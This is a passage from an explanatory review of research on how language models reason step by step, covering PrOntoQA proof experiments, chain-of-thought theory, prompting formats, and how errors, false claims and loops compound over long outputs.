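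2. It places an individual at a random point in the hierarchy ("Fae is a cat") and climbs by modus ponens for one, three or five steps, known as hops. The last conclusion is the thing to prove.
3. A simple grammar turns the ontology into English sentences, which form the context of the question.
4. The same grammar turns the proof into a worked solution and a true-or-false question.

The hierarchy has no side branches, but the reasoning can fork where a concept has both a property and a higher concept. For example, from "Fae is a carnivore" one can conclude either that Fae is not herbivorous or that Fae is a mammal.

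The generator also inserts a distracting sentence. If the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, the distractor might be "Every insect is not a vertebrate". Without the distractor, text-davinci-002 answered almost perfectly, and it could do so without reasoning. Each property appeared in only one sentence of the context, so the presence or absence of "not" in that sentence revealed the answer.

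Every prompt had eight worked examples from the same generator, followed by a new question. Most of the analysis used invented concept names such as "wumpus", so that the model can't answer from memory.

Because the grammar is so simple, it also works in reverse. A parser turns each sentence the model writes into a logical formula, so that "Every cat is a carnivore" becomes

$$\forall x\,(\text{cat}(x) \rightarrow \text{carnivore}(x))$$

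The program then tries to derive that formula from the context and the earlier steps, and counts how many applications of a rule this takes. It also compares the step with the reference proof. For the problem about Mo, the main classes would look like this:

| Kind of step | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Follows by one application of a rule and belongs to the reference proof | "Mo is a velk" after "Mo is a torb" |
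| Misleading | Follows from lines of the reference proof but isn't part of it | "Mo is a posk" after "Mo is a torb" |
| Non-atomic | Follows, but skips a step | "Mo is a velk" straight after "Mo is a glim" |
| Broadly valid | Follows only by a rule that the exemplars never used | "Every glim is a velk" |
| Invalid | Doesn't follow | "Every velk is a glim" |

These classes overlap, since a step can be both non-atomic and misleading. Saparov and He count a proof as correct if a path of acceptable steps connects the premises to the conclusion. A correct proof may therefore contain an invalid step if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. They tried stricter and looser standards for an acceptable step. Across 48 experiments with 400 questions each, the loosest standard, which accepts any valid step, agreed best with the share of true-or-false questions answered correctly.

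### Sound steps in the wrong direction

Of the GPT-3 models Saparov and He tested, only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled one and three hops well. With five hops, when the context listed the facts in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only 54.5% of its proofs were correct even by the loosest standard.

Its individual steps were much better than that. In the five-hop problems with invented names, 93.2% were strictly valid, meaning that they used only the rules in the exemplars. Another 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. (These shares add up to 101.5%, so they can't all be exact.)

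Saparov and He looked at the first non-canonical step in each failed proof to find out where it went wrong. In the largest model, this step was far more often valid but misleading than invalid. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first with an invalid or skipped step. So in these models, size improved the ability to make valid inferences more than the ability to choose which ones to make.

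In one of the failures, Alex is a zumpus and the question is whether Alex is hot. The correct proof climbs four levels to "Alex is a dumpus" and then uses the fact that no dumpus is hot. The model reached "dumpus" correctly but then continued, with valid steps, to "vumpus" and "numpus". "Numpus" was the top of the hierarchy, so the model could climb no further, and it wrote "Numpuses are jompuses", which isn't in the context. Jompuses were at the bottom. From there the model climbed back to "zumpus", where it had started, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "True".

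The template may have contributed to this. Most of each exemplar repeats one unit (Alex is an A, every A is a B, Alex is a B), so the most regular continuation is another such unit, even where the proof should use a property and stop. The model's probabilities fit this interpretation. In a similar problem about someone called Polly, a correct solution had an average log probability of −0.047 per token, and a wrong one that continued past that point had −0.022, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 95% and 98%. The extra steps were very easy to predict, but an average per token favours long and repetitive texts, so it doesn't show that the model preferred the wrong proof as a whole.

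If finished proofs don't show a model how to choose a path, exemplars that include the search might. Saparov and He therefore wrote exemplars that follow one path to a dead end, then go back and take another. With these, 55% of the proofs were correct, practically the same as before. They also sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the one with the most combined support, which gave 56%. Both tests had only 100 questions, which gave a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so they could have missed a modest improvement but not a large one.

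So premise 3 looks fairly good for single steps. But these experiments can't show how much of the validity came from the exemplars, because every prompt contained eight valid proofs and there was no comparison with invalid ones. Invalid exemplars had done only limited damage in other tasks, so text-davinci-002 might have reasoned just as validly without such good examples.

### Harder rules

In 2023 Saparov and colleagues extended the dataset from modus ponens to six rules and proofs that combine them, and called the new version PrOntoQA-OOD. The five added rules are proof by cases, proof by contradiction, joining two facts with "and", taking one fact out of an "and" statement, and adding an alternative with "or". According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), Saparov and colleagues found that accuracy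 decreases as the correct proof gets longer.

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, used this dataset to test open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They asked 100 questions for each rule and put eight worked exemplars in the prompt, or three for the GPT-2 models, which have less room for a prompt. All the models scored above 95% on the three simple rules. On proof by cases, a GPT-2 model with 762 million weights scored 0%, while an OpenELM model with 1.1 billion scored 53%. On proof by contradiction, the largest GPT-2 model scored 0%, while a Stable LM model of nearly the same size scored 22%.

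Hsiao and Dutta conclude that reasoning improves sharply above a threshold of about 1.6 billion weights. Their own results are strong evidence against this. An OpenELM model with 270 million weights scored 41% on proof by cases, far above a GPT-2 model nearly three times its size.

The threshold is therefore doubtful, and model family seems to matter at least as much as size. The GPT-2 models also had fewer exemplars, and a 256-token output limit may have cut some long proofs short.

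These results show that demonstrating a rule isn't always enough for a model to apply it correctly. The smallest GPT-2 model failed a one-step problem even with three examples of modus ponens in the prompt. The task was to prove that Wren is transparent, given that Wren is a sterpus and that sterpuses are transparent. The model repeated both facts correctly but then concluded "Wren is a sterpus", copying the form of the argument but ending with the wrong word.

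Hsiao and Dutta then fine-tuned six of the smallest models on 1,800 worked proofs. With no exemplars in the prompt, the fine-tuned models scored above 90% on modus ponens and the three simple rules. Results for the other two rules were erratic. One model rose from 3% to 46% on proof by contradiction, and another fell from 19% to 0% on proof by cases.

Larger models may have learned the inference rules in training. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested models on proofs in OWL, a formal language for ontologies, using prompts with and without the rules. Including the rules made much less difference to OpenAI's o4-mini than to Qwen3-32B, which suggests that o4-mini had already learned them. Across three ontologies, o4-mini got 93% to 99% of its steps and 86% to 98% of its whole derivations right.

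### What newer models do at a fork

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, also studied the problem of choosing the next step, but with reasoning models. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of levels a prover must search before it can tell which next step is right. At "Mo is a torb", the lookahead is 2, because the first level contains "velk" and "posk" and the second contains "blue". Even a long proof has a lookahead of 1 if it has no forks.

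They generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 exits, and asked only for the next step of the proof. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64, then settled near the level of random guessing, which is one half for two exits and one quarter for four. GPT-4o's apparent lead on the hardest problems arose only because it answered in a few words and so guessed more often.

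The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so running out of space doesn't explain the collapse. The order of the facts mattered a great deal, as it had for text-davinci-002. In a version of the task with numbered nodes instead of sentences, the models failed on long chains even without forks. But when the prompt listed the links in the order the path used them, all the models were nearly perfect.

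Rameshkumar and colleagues also read R1's reasoning on 20 of the numbered problems where it had wrongly reported that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked a link it needed, then explored the wrong branch in steps that were consistent with one another. As in 2022, sound steps followed a mistake, but here the mistake was often missing a fact rather than choosing badly between known facts.

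Training can improve the choice considerably. Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to give the next step without writing any reasoning first. They started with short lookaheads and increased them by 8 each time the model reached 98% accuracy. The model reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When it was trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, with the same amount of computation, it stayed at about 45%. Progress slowed as the lookahead grew, and a curve fitted to this model's progress levels off at a lookahead of about 324.

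The benefit was smaller outside the training task. On a version of PrOntoQA with deeper proofs, a larger Qwen3 model scored 57.1% after this staged training and 52.0% after training without stages. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* that gains from fine-tuning on written deductions can also carry over to other tasks.

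The broadest recent test of proof writing is ProofGrid, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) introduced in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They gave 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, a simple proof language that a short prompt can explain. A program checks each proof, allows small notation errors and reports the first real error. On a basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. No model solved the most difficult tasks.

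Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the leading models were often surprisingly good at planning a proof but unreliable at carrying it out. Saparov and He found the opposite. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the tasks also differ. PrOntoQA uses a single rule in a single sentence frame, so a valid next step nearly copies something in the context, and even a tiny transformer can learn to produce one. A proof in ProofGrid may need several rules, and the model has to write it in an unfamiliar notation.

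They also found that models often write an inference in the middle of a proof that they reject when shown it alone. Recognising a bad step and avoiding it are evidently different abilities, which is a problem for premise 3, because a model that can identify violations of a rule and follows the format can still break the rule.

### Why chaining familiar steps helps

Writing out steps can improve an answer even though it adds no information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the way training data is organised. Most documents cover a few closely related things. An article about France names its capital, and an article about Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts describe the climate of "France's capital". A model can learn both facts well without ever seeing France and Paris's climate mentioned together. If it first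 writes that the capital is Paris, it can use both facts to describe the capital's climate.

In terms of probability, suppose A influences C only through B. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

and a model that has learned the two factors on the right can work out the left side without having seen A and C together.

In this example with invented numbers, A, B and C are yes-or-no variables. B matches A 90% of the time and C matches B 90% of the time, so C matches A 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Suppose the model has learned each link imperfectly and estimates it at 80%. It has never seen A with C, so its direct answer is 50%. If it reasons through B, it gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which is still wrong but much closer to 82%.

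Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data only ever shows neighbours together. Their ideal learner fits the data but also has a pull towards uniform predictions. For neighbours, its estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. For variables it has never seen together, only the uniform part is left. Going through the intermediate variables keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the true relationship, where $0 < \lambda < 1$, so

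$$\text{squared bias with steps} = (1-\lambda)^2 \times \text{squared bias without steps}$$

They call the difference the reasoning gap. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.75 for each link and about 0.56 for two links together, so the steps cut the squared bias by about 81%. With ten such links, $\lambda$ would be under 0.06 and the steps would hardly help. The theorem shows only that steps reduce the bias, so some bias may remain.

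Prystawski and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which variables directly influence others. Each net had 100 yes-or-no variables. They trained small transformers from scratch on a million samples per net. Each sample listed the values of only some variables, in lines such as "X42=1", and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in a sample. After training, they gave the transformer the value of one variable in a pair and measured how accurately it predicted the other, either directly or after writing values for variables in between.

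When the samples came from local neighbourhoods of the net, intermediate variables made the predictions clearly more accurate. The gain was almost the same whether the researchers or the network chose those variables. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate variables also brought little benefit when each sample showed nearly the whole net, or when the neighbourhoods came from a different net, so that variables appearing together had little to do with each other. In that last case the network had no reliable links to chain, and its predictions stayed close to each value's overall frequency.

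The network trained on local data also needed less training when it used steps, closely matching the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A network that saw all the variables, including the pairs in question, needed more than three times as much training to do equally well without steps.

Prystawski and colleagues say that their findings apply mainly to zero-shot prompting and less to prompts with worked examples. PrOntoQA also puts the links between invented concepts like "zumpus" and "tumpus" in the prompt rather than in the training data, so the theory covers them only by analogy. Detours also did less harm in the Bayes nets, where the length of the reasoning had little effect on accuracy. In PrOntoQA, the longer text-davinci-002 spent off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

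Still, the theory suggests that a worked example can lead a model to write the intermediate steps, but that the model's training largely determines how accurate each step is.

### Prompts that impose a deductive form

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) aims to make reasoning more valid by using a stricter template. It splits every step into two prompts, each with five exemplars. In the selection prompt, the model gets the question and all the facts, and selects the facts needed next in the form "We know that ... and ... Therefore". In the inference prompt, it gets only the selected facts and infers what follows from them. The program adds the result to the list of facts and repeats the process. For Mo, the model might select "Mo is a torb" and "Every torb is a velk", and then infer "Mo is a velk".

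They tested this method on ten logical reasoning tasks, using a model of 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Gopher family. The method nearly tripled the model's performance compared with direct answers and nearly doubled it compared with ordinary chain of thought. With the method, the model often beat a Gopher model 40 times its size.

The results also depended on restricting how the model selected facts. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts, even though the exemplars only copied them from the context. They therefore had the program score each fact in the context by its probability and pick the highest, so no made-up fact could be selected at this stage. Creswell and Shanahan kept this restriction in a later system, described in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022).

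Selection-Inference also hides the question and the unused facts from the inference prompt, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. The model therefore doesn't have to decide when to stop, which it got wrong in the problem about Alex. The large gain comes from all of these measures together, none of which checks whether an inference is valid.

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did add a checker. Their format, Natural Program, numbers every premise and requires each step to cite the ones it uses. With one worked exemplar in the prompt, the model first lists what the question states and then reasons from that list. If the facts about Mo are numbers 1 to 6, in the order given earlier, and the question is number 7, the solution would be:

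- #8 (by #6 #1) Mo is a torb.
- #9 (by #8 #2) Mo is a velk.
- #10 (by #9 #3) Mo is blue.

The citations make it possible to check whether a step follows by using a second prompt that contains only that step and its premises. Ling and colleagues had found that checking a whole solution at once was nearly useless. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo 50 sound and 50 faulty solutions from each of six datasets. It accepted at least 96% of the sound ones but caught no more than 6% of the faulty ones, for an overall accuracy of about 50%. Adding two worked examples of checking made no real difference on five of the datasets. On the sixth, which contains questions about dates, the share of faulty solutions it caught rose from 4% to 26%.

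They suspected that irrelevant premises distracted the model, and they report that it checked short steps quite reliably when given only the necessary premises. The complete system also samples several solutions and takes a vote. It improved the rigour of the reasoning and the answers on complex tasks, but those improvements come from the checker and the vote as well as the format.

Even a perfect checker of this kind would accept "#9 (by #8 #4) Mo is a posk", because the premises are real, the citation is accurate and the conclusion follows. Numbering the premises makes invalid steps easier to find, but it doesn't make the choice at the fork any easier.

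### When the conclusion is believable

The plausibility of a conclusion often affects how a language model reasons, though it has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. Saparov and He ran their experiments with three kinds of ontology: invented, true, and false. The true ones were based on real animals and other familiar concepts, while the false ones arranged real concepts at random, so the context might state that all mammals are cats. All three kinds used the same rules, sentence frames and number of exemplars.

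Text-davinci-002 did much better with true ontologies. Its accuracy didn't fall even when proofs lengthened from three to five hops, apparently because it could skip steps by using background knowledge. This raises the score, but it also means the model was partly recalling the answer instead of deriving it. Someone who tests a prompt only on familiar material could easily mistake recall for deduction.

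False ontologies gave slightly worse results than invented ones, so contradicting the model's knowledge did a little harm. The random arrangement of the false ontologies doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is unbelievable, and a test designed around unbelievable conclusions might find a stronger effect. Saparov and He note that Dasgupta and colleagues had also found weaker reasoning in invented and counterfactual settings.

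Arkoudas and Batzoglou used abstract symbols in ProofGrid to remove the influence of content. On this benchmark, o4-mini usually ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models, despite its reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the contrast to memorised mathematical knowledge, which is of little use with abstract symbols. ProofGrid's unfamiliar notation and stricter marking probably contributed too, since it checks every line while the AIME checks only the final answer.

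## How a model's own earlier steps affect later ones

Premise 4 is that each sound step becomes context that supports the next. If so, an unsound step should make later steps more likely to be wrong, because a model conditions on whatever it has written, right or wrong. In the chair problem, a model that writes 30 − 12 = 16 will probably then write 16 + 20 = 36. The addition is correct, but the answer is wrong because the model used the incorrect 16.

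A mistake might also make new, unrelated mistakes more likely. After writing 30 − 12 = 16, the model might be more likely to write 4 × 5 = 22, although the second calculation doesn't use the first. Anyone who calculates on paper can carry a wrong number forward, but an increase in unrelated errors would be stranger. We should expect it from a system that continues the patterns in its context.

### The argument that long outputs must fail

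In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps in a row right with probability $p^t$. When $p$ is 99%, the probability of getting every step right is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

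Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to ask how long a task can get before the model's success rate falls to some level $s$. Call that length $H$. Then

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, this is $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
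|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. The formula that LeCun used to argue that these models are doomed therefore also implies that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

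It assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, that the error rate stays constant, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that real models violate them.

### Whether every token counts

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the argument treats all tokens as equally risky. In "Together that makes 18 + 20 = 38 chairs", a wrong 38 ruins the solution, but "this gives" would do just as well as "that makes". They call the consequential tokens key tokens, and cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Their formula gives the two kinds separate error rates:

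$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of key ones. If a solution of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the rest are safe, it comes out right 82% of the time.

This helps only if $k$ grows more slowly than the text. If 9% of the tokens are key at every length, success still decays exponentially, from 40% at 1,000 tokens to about 0.01% at 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that $k$ does grow slowly or levels off, and point to systems that compress a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. But those systems show how much of a text a model needs to read, not how many decisions it has to get right while writing.

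They also argue that uniform errors couldn't explain why taking a majority vote over several solutions improves accuracy. I think most statisticians would say this is wrong, since independent random errors scatter the wrong answers and leave the right one as the most common. They describe their model as a synthesis, and nobody had yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark. It is still plausible that some tokens matter far more than others in ordinary prose, but this is less reassuring for long calculations, where nearly every digit is a key token.

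In calculations of that kind, accuracy can fall even faster than $p^t$. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on repetitive tasks such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, or adding two long numbers. An answer counted only if all of it was right. On all 19 plotted curves, accuracy stayed high for short problems and then dropped more steeply than it would with a constant error rate. The drop came between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task.

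Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their data don't show that mistakes cause more mistakes, though. The probability of a flawless answer is

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{i} P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

so whatever happens after the first mistake makes no difference to it. Within a single problem, the steep drop has to come from an error rate that is higher in longer problems even when nothing has gone wrong yet. (Each prompt contained ten problems, so a mistake in one could still have affected the next.) To find out whether mistakes breed mistakes, someone has to measure the steps that come after them.

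### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. Examples in the prompt set the answer format, and the model must reply without writing out any working.

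The scoring separates new mistakes from old ones. If a model reports 60 instead of 57 and then −4 instead of −7 in its third reply, the −4 counts as right because the model correctly subtracted 64 from its own total of 60.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. By the formula, that corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Accuracy per turn also declined as the conversation went on.

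The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone explains some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong replies. Since the length was the same in every case, the errors caused this further drop.

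Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history lowered even these models' accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this has the same cause as in-context learning, since a history of wrong totals works like a long list of faulty examples.

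This is the most direct evidence for premise 4, because the experiment changed only the correctness of the earlier steps. It shows that correct earlier steps help to keep the next step accurate, and that incorrect ones make it less accurate, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, and looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) resembled the effect in the running sum. These estimates are loose because which steps count as mistakes in these messier tasks is a matter of judgement, and an agent may repeat an action simply because it can't find a better one.

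### Why thinking made the effect disappear

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before each reply. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The program also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn more independently. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

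An experiment with a non-thinking model supports the second explanation. Sinha and colleagues improved Gemma 3 12B's performance without retraining by showing it only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns they included, the better it did. Dropping earlier turns works for a running sum, because the last total contains everything the model needs from them, but it would fail for a proof in which line 40 uses line 3.

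Deleting old reasoning can't fully explain why the thinking models weren't misled by earlier errors, because the wrong totals were still in their context, and such totals did mislead models without thinking. Even when prompted to use chain of thought, Gemma 3 models got worse as the error rate in their history rose. But their history included the old reasoning, with its errors, so they differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both training and context. Training seems likely to account for part of the effect, but we can't tell how much until someone runs the same thinking model with and without its old reasoning.

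Sinha and colleagues kept Gemma's old reasoning in its history because, when they removed it, the models soon stopped reasoning altogether. The bare answers left in the history influenced the models more than the prompt's instruction to think step by step.

Sinha and colleagues told the models to check their previous total before each new step, with little benefit. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks used up its context window and its accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves.

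Thinking also allowed much longer calculations within a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 at 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If GPT-5 never corrected a slip, its accuracy per step was about 99.99%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### False claims that follow false claims

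In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues described a similar effect in factual answers, which they called hallucination snowballing. A model makes a false statement early on, then fluently supports it with further statements that it could identify as false if given them separately. For example, a model asked whether 91 is prime might answer "yes" and then justify that answer with more false claims, even though 91 is 7 × 13.

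Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how the link between one unsupported claim and the next changes with model size. The models wrote long factual answers without a thinking phase, and another model with web search checked each claim. The study divided the probability that a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim by the probability that it was unsupported after a supported one. This ratio, called the relative risk, rose from 1.08 for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 1.71 for the one with 8 billion.

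Chakrabarti concludes from this and similar results that "bigger language models are less reliable", but the underlying rates suggest only that an unsupported claim makes more difference to the larger model's next claim. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, and the 8B model's 29% of the time. Multiplying by the relative risks gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model is still less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another.

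The same holds over a whole answer. Chakrabarti used LongFact++, a set of open questions on 401 topics, to estimate the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise in that share by the end. The last column is the product of the two.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
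| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

The share of unsupported claims has the biggest relative rise in the largest model, but the 4B model has the biggest rise in percentage points, about 23, compared with 17 for the largest model and 9 for the smallest. The largest model still ends with a far lower share than the smallest started with. The final column is approximate because Chakrabarti fitted the starting rates and the rises with different statistical methods.

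It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to earlier false claims. An answer about a scientist tends to open with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones. A larger model knows more of the well-known facts, so its accuracy starts higher and can fall further. Two false claims may also occur together because both concern a subject the model knows little about. Chakrabarti reduced this second problem by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the relative risk stayed above 1. However, a single answer can have easy and hard passages, so differences in difficulty could still explain some of the clustering.

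Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. A program compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two differed sharply, the program made tokens with unusually large disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement constant. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. When the program intervened only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims.

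So a model can often avoid a second false claim even with the first still in the context. This doesn't show that the first claim caused the second, because the stronger model may have knowledge that the weaker one lacks. Replacing the first false claim with a true one, as Sinha and colleagues did with the totals, would be a better test.

A model's own uncertainty may be less useful for catching errors that follow other errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers several times, was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The models may have been more consistent about the later claims because the earlier text had already settled what they would say.

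### Loops

A model can also get stuck without making a mistake. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models on AIME problems. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model looped in 76% of its responses, and a version with 32 billion weights looped in 37%. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third.

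In one response, the model had to pair up twelve letters into six words. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept deriving that each word is a pair in alphabetical order, and finally repeated that true statement endlessly. In another, it made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake several more times.

Pipis and colleagues attribute the first kind of loop to the difficulty of learning which step makes progress. Suppose that in the training text, the next step makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the model can't learn which of five possible steps makes progress, the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable single option, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Small transformers that they trained to find paths through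 a diagram looped in this way.

The second kind of loop arises because a model's errors are correlated over time. When it faces a similar decision again, it tends to make the same choice. The repeated text then strengthens either kind of loop, because the model becomes more confident in a repetition each time it writes it. An induction head would have this effect, since each repetition gives it another match to copy from.

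The context doesn't make a loop inevitable, though. When Pipis and colleagues had a stronger model, QwQ-32B, continue the text from just before the final loop in the letter problem, it made progress. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on QwQ-32B's output, but with greedy decoding it looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. The smaller model's loops depended on what it had failed to learn as well as on what it had already written.

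The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be sampled. This largely stopped the loops, but the smaller models' responses remained much longer than their teacher's. Pipis and colleagues call the remedy a stopgap because the model still gives too little probability to the steps that make progress.

### Recovering from a wrong start

The $p^t$ argument assumes that models never correct themselves, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested this by planting errors in their reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), for example, a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model introduces an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or switching an operator, and the first model continues as if it had written everything itself. The paper reports that models can correct such errors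 within the same response, without being told that anything is wrong.

Larger disruptions are harder to overcome. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted four kinds of text in the thinking of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights:

- rambling with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step";
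- reasoning about an unrelated question, for example photosynthesis in the middle of a problem about polynomials;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- a wrong solution to the right question, written by a smaller model.

When the researchers asked whether a passage was helpful, most of the models recognised the first three kinds well but were poor at spotting wrong solutions. All four kinds lowered the models' accuracy when planted in their own thinking. This included unrelated reasoning, which the models could easily identify but tended to continue. The models could recognise a bad passage and still be influenced by it, as with the invalid inferences in ProofGrid.

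In three model families, when the researchers planted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue it. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped a good deal when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch.

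These tests are demanding. Some of the planted passages were complete solutions with a final answer, so a model had to reconsider a question that its context presented as settled. The models also hadn't written the passages themselves and might not have written anything like them. Two later experiments used models' own failed solutions.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) studied failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, in thinking mode, at problems from the 2026 AIME. The researchers cut each attempt at ten equally spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each. In the attempts they plotted, continuations from early points often succeeded, but at some later point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. The failure seems to have come from a particular stretch of the reasoning, roughly as Arbuzov and colleagues would predict, rather than from errors accumulating slowly. Much of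 the text before the drop was therefore still worth keeping.

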